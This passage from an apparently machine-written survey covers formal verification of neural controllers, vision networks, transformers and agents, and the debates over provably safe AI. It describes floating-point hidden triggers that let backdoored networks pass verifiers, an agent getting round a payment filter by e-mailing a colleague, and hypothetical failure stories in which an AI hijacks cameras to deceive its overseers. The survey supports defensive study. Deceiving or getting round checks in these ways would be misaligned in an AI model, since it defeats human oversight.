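2. If it finds one, the program stores selected moments from that run as negative examples. Recordings of the real environment serve as positive examples.
3. A classifier draws a new boundary that keeps every positive example inside and excludes the negative ones as far as it can.
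4. The loop repeats until the falsifier finds no violation.

The new bound therefore excludes the behaviours that would defeat this particular controller, provided that the recordings contain nothing like them. This looks like fitting the environment to the desired answer, but the loop may never exclude a recorded behaviour, and the statistical guarantee rests on that rule. For a boundary with p features and N independent recordings, the probability that more than a fraction ε of new observations fall outside is at most

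Σ C(N, j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to p + 2.

The j = 0 term is the formula for the single bound W. Each additional feature adds a term, so a more flexible boundary needs more data for the same confidence.

In one test, an automated car had to change lanes in front of a human driver. The data came from a database covering more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. Without a learned bound, the falsifier could always defeat the controller by making the human driver accelerate and block the lane. With the bound, the falsifier found no further violation after four rounds. It did find a crash when Chen and colleagues removed the collision constraint from the controller, so the learned bound had not made the task trivial.

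Here "verified" means only that a random search found no violation, though a sound verifier could replace that search. The independence assumption is harder to fix because successive moments in one recording resemble each other, so a million of them carry far less information than a million separate encounters. People may also drive differently near an automated car than they did in the recordings.

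### Controllers that act at intervals

Many proofs in continuous time assume that the controller updates its action at every instant, but a computer measures the state, calculates an action and holds it until the next cycle. Take the plant ẋ = x + u with u = −10x. If the controller acts continuously, then ẋ = −9x, and V = x² proves that every run converges to zero. If it acts every 0.25 seconds and holds its action in between, one cycle turns x into

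e^0.25·x − 10·(e^0.25 − 1)·x ≈ −1.56x,

so the state swings from side to side and grows by more than half each time. The sampled loop converges only if the period is shorter than about 0.2 seconds. The continuous-time proof gives no hint of this limit.

A discrete-time proof has the opposite weakness, because it can miss what happens between steps, as in Bak and Tran's once-a-second check for collisions. Selvaraj and colleagues' model avoids both problems. The controller sets an action, and the car then moves for any length of time up to T before the next cycle. The requirement must hold whenever that time ends, and since it can end at any moment up to T, the proof covers every moment in between.

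Computing the action also takes time. Suppose the action in the running example arrives one step late, so that it depends on the previous state. With k = 1.2, no disturbance, and current and previous states both equal to 1, the first step gives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The second action is still based on the earlier state of 1, so it pushes the state to −1.2. The controller that best withstands larger disturbances therefore fails with a one-step delay, while k = 0.6 remains safe. A proof can include the delay by treating the previous state as an additional state variable, which makes the verification problem larger.

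### Controllers that estimate the state

Most of the proofs in earlier sections give the controller the exact state. In practice it receives an estimate x + e, where e is the estimation error. If someone can guarantee |e| ≤ η, the error becomes one more universally quantified variable:

for all x, e and w with |x| ≤ 1, |e| ≤ η and |w| ≤ 0.1, |1.2x + π(x + e) + w| ≤ 1.

For the controller u = −kx with k ≥ 0, the worst case is |1.2 − k| + kη + 0.1. Raising η from 0 to 0.1 shrinks the safe range of k from 0.3–2.1 to about 0.33–1.91. The error has the largest effect when k is large, because the controller multiplies the error by k.

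This form of proof takes η for granted, but when the estimate comes from an observer, as in the quadrotor with lidar, the error also changes over time. Suppose the sensor returns y = x + v with |v| ≤ 0.05, and the observer updates its estimate z by

z′ = 1.2z + u + 1.2(y − z).

Subtracting x′ gives e′ = 1.2v − w, so |e′| ≤ 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16. An error within 0.16 therefore stays within 0.16. With u = −1.2z, the next state is x′ = −1.2e + w, so |x′| ≤ 0.292. The bounds |x| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.16 therefore define an invariant set, and the proof covers both the controller and the observer if the first estimate is off by at most 0.16.

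The neural observers of Yang and colleagues have a similar form. If h(x) is the sensor reading expected in state x and φ is the observer's network, their update is

z′ = f(z, u) + φ(z, y − h(z)) − φ(z, 0).

The last two terms cancel when the reading is exactly as expected, so a perfect estimate stays perfect whatever the weights of φ. Since their model has no sensor noise or wind, they can prove that the error tends to zero. In the running example, the disturbance and the sensor add error at every step, so a proof can bound the error but cannot show that it tends to zero. A camera is even harder to handle because h rarely has a simple formula.

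The table compares how much three settings of k tolerate. Its last two columns assume |w| ≤ 0.1, and the last one also assumes an exact state and a first action based on the starting state.

| Setting | Largest disturbance | Largest estimation error | One-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | safe, with no margin |
| k = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | safe |
| k = 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | unsafe |

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

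Verifiers treat networks as functions of real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, gives 0. The result is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the order is 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

That difference is enough to hide an unsafe controller. Write s for this sum and let

u = −1.2x + 2(1 − s).

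Over the real numbers, s is 1, so a verifier correctly proves that x′ = w. A chip that computes s from left to right in single precision gets 0, so it adds 2 to every action and sends the state to about 2. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built classifiers with hidden triggers of this kind, which respond to the machine's precision or order of operations. On the machine the attacker targets, the network changes its predictions for most inputs. Every verifier they tested approved networks that then malfunctioned.

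A proof can have *theoretical soundness*, meaning that it holds for the real-number network, without having *practical soundness*, meaning that it holds for the program that runs. Verification in exact arithmetic does not establish practical soundness, because the chip does not compute the exact result. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding always encloses the real-number result, but it is certain to enclose the chip's result only if it accounts for the order in which the chip performs operations. Parallel hardware can change that order from one run to the next, so a deployed network may have several possible outputs for a single input.

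An attack can exploit rounding errors even in a network that nobody has manipulated. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used image classifiers with ordinary robust training and MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then took the most dangerous change the verifier could find and added random perturbations of about 2 parts in 10 million until rounding errors altered the answer. The running network contradicted the proof in 82 of 320 combinations of an image and a software implementation. With the fastest type of convolution algorithm, which also has larger rounding errors, this happened in 32 of 64 cases.

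CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, did not certify any of the dimmed images, because its bounds were too loose for such borderline proofs. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a wrong result with a network they designed. The network contained a unit that is never active over the real numbers but that rounding can switch on, and later layers could magnify the unit's tiny output to any size.

Rounding in the verifier itself can also produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier program that bounds how fast a network's output can change. For a network with two tiny weights, rounding reduced this bound to zero, so the program certified every input as robust against changes of any size. The paper's own certifier, whose code has a machine-checked proof, returns a small positive bound instead. *Lipschitz-Based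 Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines certificates of this type for networks that run in floating point.

### Making rounding part of the proof

If nobody has tampered with the controller, a proof can treat rounding as an additional disturbance. If the chip's action differs from π(x) by at most E in every state, a proof for |w| ≤ 0.1 + E covers the deployed controller, since the physical plant does no rounding. With k = 1.2, the example has a margin of 0.9, far more than the rounding error of one ordinary multiplication. But the bound E must also be proved for the particular chip and program. In the manipulated controller above, E is 2. Jia and Rinard reject verifying a slightly stricter property and hoping that the difference absorbs the error, because a network can magnify rounding errors without limit.

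Szász and colleagues discuss three sounder remedies. An exact solver can work with exact fractions, but it is probably too slow for large networks, and its result holds only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, is more practical, but the analysis must match the algorithm that the deployed software uses. The third remedy restricts the network's activations to multiples of s₀ and its weights to multiples of s₁, so that each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is off by less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ removes the error. Szász and colleagues also consider fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, a promising way to make verification sound in practice. It is probably easier to use in a controller with a few hundred units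 than in a large image network.

### Testing verifiers and checking their proofs

Programming errors can make a verifier unsound even without rounding. In the 2023 verifier competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a set of vision networks. No other tool had found a counterexample, so the results looked impressive until an error was found in Marabou's use of an external solver. *SoundnessBench* cites this case as a reason to plant counterexamples, so that the right answer is known in advance. It also includes properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers cannot assume every property is false. Kaulen and colleagues note that every property in the version for the 2025 competition was false, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. The Boolean formulas that the 2026 competition encoded as networks serve the same purpose.

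Such tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. The validity of a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network, so even a counterexample is not an absolute test of a proof. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore fixed one version of that software as the reference. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results, though reproducible with this version, still depend on the implementation.

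A *proof-producing verifier* also outputs a record that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the controller with k = 1, where x′ = 0.2x + w, the record could be the multipliers 0.2 and 1. The checker multiplies x ≤ 1 by 0.2 and w ≤ 0.1 by 1, then adds the results to get x′ ≤ 0.3. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, and it can use exact fractions. For a larger ReLU network, the record is a tree of cases with a list of multipliers for each. The checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility.

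SoundnessBench points out that proof production works only in verifiers that have it built in, so it cannot test most other tools. The proof records can also become very large when branch and bound needs millions of cases. A checked record proves a statement about the network in real-number arithmetic. Checking would catch an error like the one in Marabou, but it would accept the proof for the controller with the hidden sum, because the verifier's reasoning about that controller is correct in real-number arithmetic.

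### A specification that misses its purpose

As Manganaris and colleagues write, formal methods aim to ensure that a system behaves "as desired". That phrase is ambiguous until someone writes down a model and a specification, and even these can give it the wrong meaning.

In the driving model of Selvaraj and colleagues, the car was supposed to stop safely for obstacles in its path, including stationary ones. This requirement was formalized as x ≤ c, which means that the car has not passed the obstacle's current position. KeYmaera X proved this formula, but it holds even when the car is 0.1 m from the obstacle and can no longer stop. The environment model hid the coming collision. Requiring c − x ≥ v²/(2b), so that the car must always be able to stop, would have exposed it, because the proof would have failed at this state, before the environment could move the obstacle.

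The second model satisfies x ≤ c even more trivially, because the car never moves. It starts at rest, where its braking distance is zero, and the driving program may not request an acceleration that would move it further than that distance. A second requirement, that the car eventually reach some point down an empty road, would have revealed the problem.

### What run-time monitoring can detect

A monitor is a program that checks a proof's assumptions while the system runs. In the running example, it can reconstruct each disturbance from w = x′ − 1.2x − u and raise an alarm if |w| exceeds 0.1. The alarm comes after the disturbance has acted, so its usefulness depends on the margin. With k = 1.2, a disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to at most 0.3, which leaves time to slow down or switch to a backup. With k = 0.3, the state may already be at 1.2 when the alarm is raised.

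If the monitor's estimate of x is accurate only to within η, its value for w can be off by 2.2η. With η = 0.1 this error is 0.22, more than twice the disturbance the monitor is supposed to detect, and with η = 0.01 it is a tolerable 0.022. The monitor can also compare sensor readings with the observer's predictions, but a sensor with a constant offset may agree with them perfectly. A learned bound is easier to monitor over a long period than at a single step. If the proof allows one violation in 200 and the monitor counts one in 20, the environment has probably changed since the recordings were made.

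A clock can easily detect late control actions. Rounding is also easier to check during operation than in advance, because the monitor only has to consider the current state. It can recalculate the action in exact arithmetic and compare it with the chip's result, which would expose the hidden sum at the first step.

A monitor helps less when the assumption is badly chosen. In the driving example, the monitor would report that the obstacle was closer than the braking distance only when the car was 0.1 m away and needed 0.54 m to stop. Assumptions that are too narrow cause constant alarms, as in the highway simulations of Prebet and colleagues. Monitoring the assumptions also cannot reveal a specification that fails to express what was intended, since they may all hold while the car never moves.

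## Vision networks, language models and other large systems

All the networks in the 2026 closed-loop competition have fewer than a thousand units. A driving network that works from camera images receives thousands of numbers at every step, and a large language model has billions of weights. As Manganaris and colleagues observe, the complexity that made learned robot controllers successful also seems to limit confidence in them.

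Vision networks, language models and similar systems are hard to verify because the network may be too large, it may have too many inputs, or nobody may have written down a specification and an environment model. A faster verifier would help with the first two problems but not with a missing specification, because a verifier needs a condition to check.

Size alone is often the smallest of these obstacles. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved every problem for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems let only one pixel vary.

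### Counting boxes

Dividing the range of each of n inputs into ten intervals gives 10ⁿ boxes. A verifier that checked a billion boxes per second could check the million boxes for six inputs in a millisecond. For 1,000 inputs, it would need 10⁹⁹¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

Branch and bound avoids such uniform grids, and for images it usually splits on units instead of inputs. For example, suppose a controller reads 1,000 pixels, each between −1 and 1, and passes their average s to two units, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). Restricting one pixel to positive values reduces the width of the range of s only from 2 to 1.999. Even after 999 such cuts, s can still be slightly negative, so both units remain undecided. Splitting once on the sign of s decides both units.

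It also helps to describe the permitted inputs with fewer variables. Many proofs about cameras do this, partly for another reason.

### Which images belong to a state

In the running example, x′ = 1.2x + u + w, the action u must be at most −0.3 at x = 1 and at least 0.3 at x = −1. Suppose the controller sees only an image, and the environment model allows every image in every state. The same image can then appear at both states, and the controller's one response to it is wrong in at least one of them. No controller passes, however good it is. The condition has to say which images can occur where:

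for all x, w and o with |x| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.1 and o in O(x), |1.2x + π(o) + w| ≤ 1,

where O(x) is the set of images that the camera can produce in state x.

O(x), the image the controller receives in state x, is hard to write down. An image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 grey levels has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values, and hardly any of them look like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. The usual substitute is a *generative model*, a network trained to produce the image for a given state. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network that takes the state as input, so the methods for ordinary closed loops apply again.

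*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* introduced this approach for the taxiing aircraft described in the first section. The researchers trained a generator on 10,000 images taken along a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two *latent variables* that account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Because their verifier could not handle this generator, they trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. Joining the simpler network to the controller reduced the number of inputs from 128 to four.

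The analysis divides the states into 16,384 cells and bounds the steering angle in each one over all images that the generator can produce there. It proves that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The proof is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. For starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stops changing, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

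The guarantee covers only images that the generator can draw. One version of the simplified generator drew only the stretches between centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have applied to a runway without dashes. The researchers measured such gaps by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can draw. They also found that extreme values of the latent variables often produced faulty images, so they cut the range of each variable from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square and made the proof easier. The cut was reasonable because the distance measure hardly changed, but they made this change to the environment model after seeing the first verification results.

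### Emergency braking from camera images

In a harder test, a car has to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second using that estimate and the car's true speed. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) replaced the camera with an image generator and divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, but their verifier was inconclusive for 38% of them.

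*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all of these cells. Its procedure first simulates many runs from each cell to look for crashes. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards, splits cells and units where the bounds are loose, and tries to bound several steps at once. Finally, it works backwards from the collision to show that the sets computed so far cannot lead there. The backward step produced 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs, and bounding several steps at once produced only three.

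| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | No verdict | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went into the cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. Some of the crashes may be unavoidable, because a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 25 metres to stop at the model's strongest braking, 7.93 m/s².

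The last row of the table uses, as its camera model, a small *world model* that Akinwande and colleagues trained. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting, each with a stated range. The noise that a standard generator uses has no physical meaning, so no one can tell which conditions a proof for a range of noise values covers. The world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the colour generator it replaces. On a scale of image similarity where 1 means identical, it scores 0.823 on images it was not trained on, and the old generator scores 0.489. Nearly all the cells without a verdict in that row had not yet been analysed. The researchers estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

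This proof lets the latent variables change at every step, which is stricter than reality requires, since the car has to stop safely even if the lighting flickers 20 times a second. The proof may still miss real cases, because no theorem relates the world model to the camera, and the images in both training and testing came from a simulator. A run may also crash only because the model drew an image that the camera would never produce, so the crashes need the same caution as the proofs.

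The type of vision network also affects how long verification takes. The colour results are for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. The original benchmark used *attention*, the mechanism behind language models. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million parameters. The largest network was the hardest to verify, although it estimates distances more than twice as accurately as the other two.

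### Bounding the perception error instead

A proof can also leave out images and assume only a bound η on the vision network's estimation error, as in the previous section. The verifier then never analyses the vision network, so the network's size does not matter.

The difficulty is then to justify the error bound η. The large attention network has an average error of 0.166 metres, but its largest error could be much greater. A network that is exactly right in 99 images out of 100 and off by 16.6 metres in the other would have the same average. The largest error in a set of independent test images gives a statistical bound, with the sample sizes given in the previous section. A proof that relies on η also allows errors to change from step to step in the most harmful way, although a real camera may never produce such a sequence. A generative model can exclude those sequences, but only if it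 is accurate.

### What verifiers can prove about transformers

Language models are *transformers*, networks that process text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token is represented by a vector of numbers. An *attention head* computes a vector called the query from one token and vectors called keys from the others, then multiplies the query with each key to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of further vectors, called values. When the input varies, the query and the keys both vary, so a verifier has to bound products of two changing quantities.

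Suppose q and k both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes bound the product qk from above, 1 + (q − k) and 1 − (q − k). Each is exact at some corners of the square, but each also has a corner where it gives 3 although the product is −1. The smaller of the two is a much better bound, but it is not linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express it with a ReLU. In this example it becomes

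1 + (q − k) − ReLU(2(q − k)).

A verifier can then replace the ReLU with a line of slope a between 0 and 1, as it does for ordinary units, and obtain the bound 1 + (1 − 2a)(q − k). Slopes 0 and 1 recover the two planes, and slope ½ gives the constant 1, which is the true maximum. Gradient methods can search for good slopes, as in α,β-CROWN.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compact language model. The property is local robustness, which means that the classification of a sentence must not change when the vectors of chosen words in it move by at most ε. Across 1,400 tasks, the method was more precise than the previous best one in most cases, but took somewhat longer. A proof covers a synonym only if its vector lies within ε of the original word's. The proof applies to only one sentence and does not show that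 the original classification was correct.

Work on language models covers still smaller pieces. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, one attention head at a time. For each of the model's 144 heads, it bounds how far the output can move in a chosen direction when the tokens the head reads vary within given sets.

The main difficulty comes from letting the query vary, rather than from the softmax. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids. If the query may vary too, the problem is NP-hard even with just two tokens in boxes. Ataei also proves that the error of the new bound shrinks about a hundredfold when the permitted change becomes ten times smaller, while the output's range of movement shrinks only about tenfold. Earlier transformer verifiers have no such guarantee,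 so a wide bound from one of them could mean either that the model is fragile or that the bound is poor. On GPT-2, the new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN for every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

These 144 separate results do not together prove a property of the text GPT-2 produces. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the verifier would have to carry its bounds through all 12 layers, including the parts between the attention heads. Each token the model produces also becomes part of the input for the next token, so a 500-token answer is a closed loop of 500 steps.

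The number of inputs is a further obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. That number is finite, so a computer with unlimited time and memory could check any precisely defined property of the answers by trying every prompt. Someone would still have to define what counts as a harmful or misleading answer.

### Checking what a language model produces

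An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, such as programs that send e-mail or transfer money. Rules for an agent's actions are often easier to state than rules for its text. Suppose an agent may spend at most £100 a day. A filter tracks the day's total s and allows a payment p only if p is not negative and s + p ≤ 100. If s is at most 100 before a payment request, it is at most 100 afterwards, so by induction the limit holds for any number of requests. Safety filters for controllers use the same construction.

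The proof would still hold if a random text generator replaced the language model, so it establishes nothing about the model. The rule allows the agent to send the whole £100 to a swindler. A rule about tool calls protects only what the tools' formal model describes, so the agent could also e-mail a colleague and ask for a larger payment, which would never pass through the filter.

Developers can require a language model to supply a proof with each program it generates. In an online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, describes how an untrusted AI system can supply a design with a proof that it meets its goals, and a trusted program can check the proof with little computation. If the checker returns a counterexample instead, the language model can try again, acting as the learner in a CEGIS loop. Nobody has to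 understand how the model found the program. But each proof covers only one program, and the model may never find one that passes.

Another participant in the same discussion argues that a program can carry a proof that it never writes outside its allotted memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is far harder to prove that a series of ordinary requests from the program will not trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, because the proof would need a model of every system the program might affect and a definition of harm for each.

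### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. The proposal combines a formal safety specification and a verifier with a *world model*, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The world model corresponds to the plant and environment model in closed-loop verification. One proposed application is DNA synthesis, where a proof would show that the risk of harmful use stays below a stated bound.

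Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned the network into a short Python program, and the verification language Dafny was then used to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. As with the programs extracted from controllers, the proof is about the program, which can then replace the network. The proof also requires an exact specification, which addition has. Tegmark concludes that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids the sale of drugs without them.

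In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson does not expect formal verification to provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. His main objection is that proofs about symbols do not give such guarantees about the physical world, where the threats arise. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but the tool did not model the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

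World models for the most serious threats would also have to include people. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects a human body would require simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at that resolution would need about a million times as much.

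He expects AI to help with finding proofs, but much less with building models and writing specifications. Progress so far fits this distinction. An AI coding assistant helped write the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, but people had already supplied the networks and the properties.

Finally, Dickson points out that someone who checks a proof about a machine must also confirm that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. This is even harder with an online chatbot, because its users cannot inspect the hardware or the weights. Abate describes AI components in engineering models as black boxes, known only through their inputs and outputs. Anyone who can only observe inputs and outputs has the same problem as the tester in the first section, who could always miss a narrow bump in the controller.

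### Narrow guarantees and broad ones

Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's individual points but concludes that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that verification is possible. He also argues that physics already describes everyday phenomena completely, and that each branch of engineering has tested models based on it. He wants infrastructure that withstands attack, such as software without security holes and chips that limit what an AI system can do. This is a narrower aim than proving that an AI system behaves well.

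A comment on Dickson's essay similarly argues that the essay attacks a stronger claim than its opponents made. According to the comment, the proposal for DNA machines was to answer narrower questions than whether an arbitrary sequence is harmless. Such questions include whether a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens, and whether an AI chip provably works only in permitted places.

The narrow version, that the machine never produces a sequence on a finite list, is much more plausible because existing methods can prove such statements about code. Proving that the machine never produces anything harmful would require a theory of harm that biology does not have. In a talk entitled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the models required for this proof "wildly past the state of the art". But the narrow proof gives less protection, since a harmful sequence missing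 from the list passes the check. The physical machine and access to it must also be secured in other ways.

Omohundro's argument from physics does not close this gap. Another participant in the discussion objects that engineers rarely derive models of fluids or semiconductors from fundamental laws. They use approximations that suit one application, fit them to measurements and add large safety margins. The proofs about cars and aircraft in earlier sections used such models, but each model covers one well-studied system, and a general AI system could affect many others.

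Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but does not think it can replace work on AI safety. He expects that developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI could not compete. Omohundro's plan leaves a similar gap, as he agrees in the discussion that an AI system might act outside the protected infrastructure and calls this problem "potentially huge".

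### A counterexample loop for alignment proposals

The exists-forall pattern also appears in research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, where nothing is yet formal enough for a verifier. Paul Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, wants to rule out AI systems that strategically deceive people and resist correction, which he calls *egregiously misaligned*. He alternates between devising a training method and devising a plausible story of how it fails. A comment on his post compares this to CEGIS, as a search for the statement

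there is an alignment proposal such that, for all plausible worlds, the proposal is safe.

The proposal plays the part of the controller, and a failure story that of the counterexample. Three rounds from the post show the similarity.

| Proposal | Failure story |
|---|---|
| People rate predicted videos of the future, and the AI chooses plans with high ratings | A plan secretly takes over the cameras and shows a pleasing fiction |
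| AI assistants help people to judge the plans | The AI predicts events off camera with a model too complex to divide among the assistants, so they cannot tell that the cameras are compromised |
| Training searches only for world models that people can understand | The model describes atoms and predicts the data without ever explaining what the atoms mean for people |

Other parts of the loop also have counterparts in Christiano's approach. He rejects a method if the resulting AI would be uncompetitive, which excludes the equivalent of a car that never leaves the garage. He looks for stories that defeat a whole family of methods, just as a strong counterexample rules out many controllers. He also checks whether the stories are possible. The first version of the third story was spurious, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A revised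 version, in which the AI's model is merely unfamiliar to people, still seemed possible to him.

If every method fails, Christiano may add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that contradict it. This narrows the environment model and carries the same danger as in the braking example, where an assumption about obstacles hid a coming collision.

The loop lacks a formal condition. Anyone can test a controller's counterexample by substituting it into the formula, but people have to judge whether a failure story is plausible and whether its outcome counts as egregious misalignment. Christiano calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise". Two researchers could therefore disagree about a counterexample without either making a logical mistake.

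Christiano's approach also lacks a complete verifier. People act as a falsifier by trying to think of failure stories, but a method may still be unsafe if they find none. At best, Christiano expects convincing arguments rather than a literal proof of safety, along with some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, and then a great deal of practical work. He puts the chance of finding a method that survives such attempts at 25% to 50%. Repeated failure to find a method would not prove that none exists, although he would then try to turn the collected stories into a general argument that none does.

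He has a precedent for making such a search precise. Early cryptographers also looked for stories, in their case about how an attacker might learn something about a secret. These stories led only gradually to exact definitions of security that they could prove theorems about.
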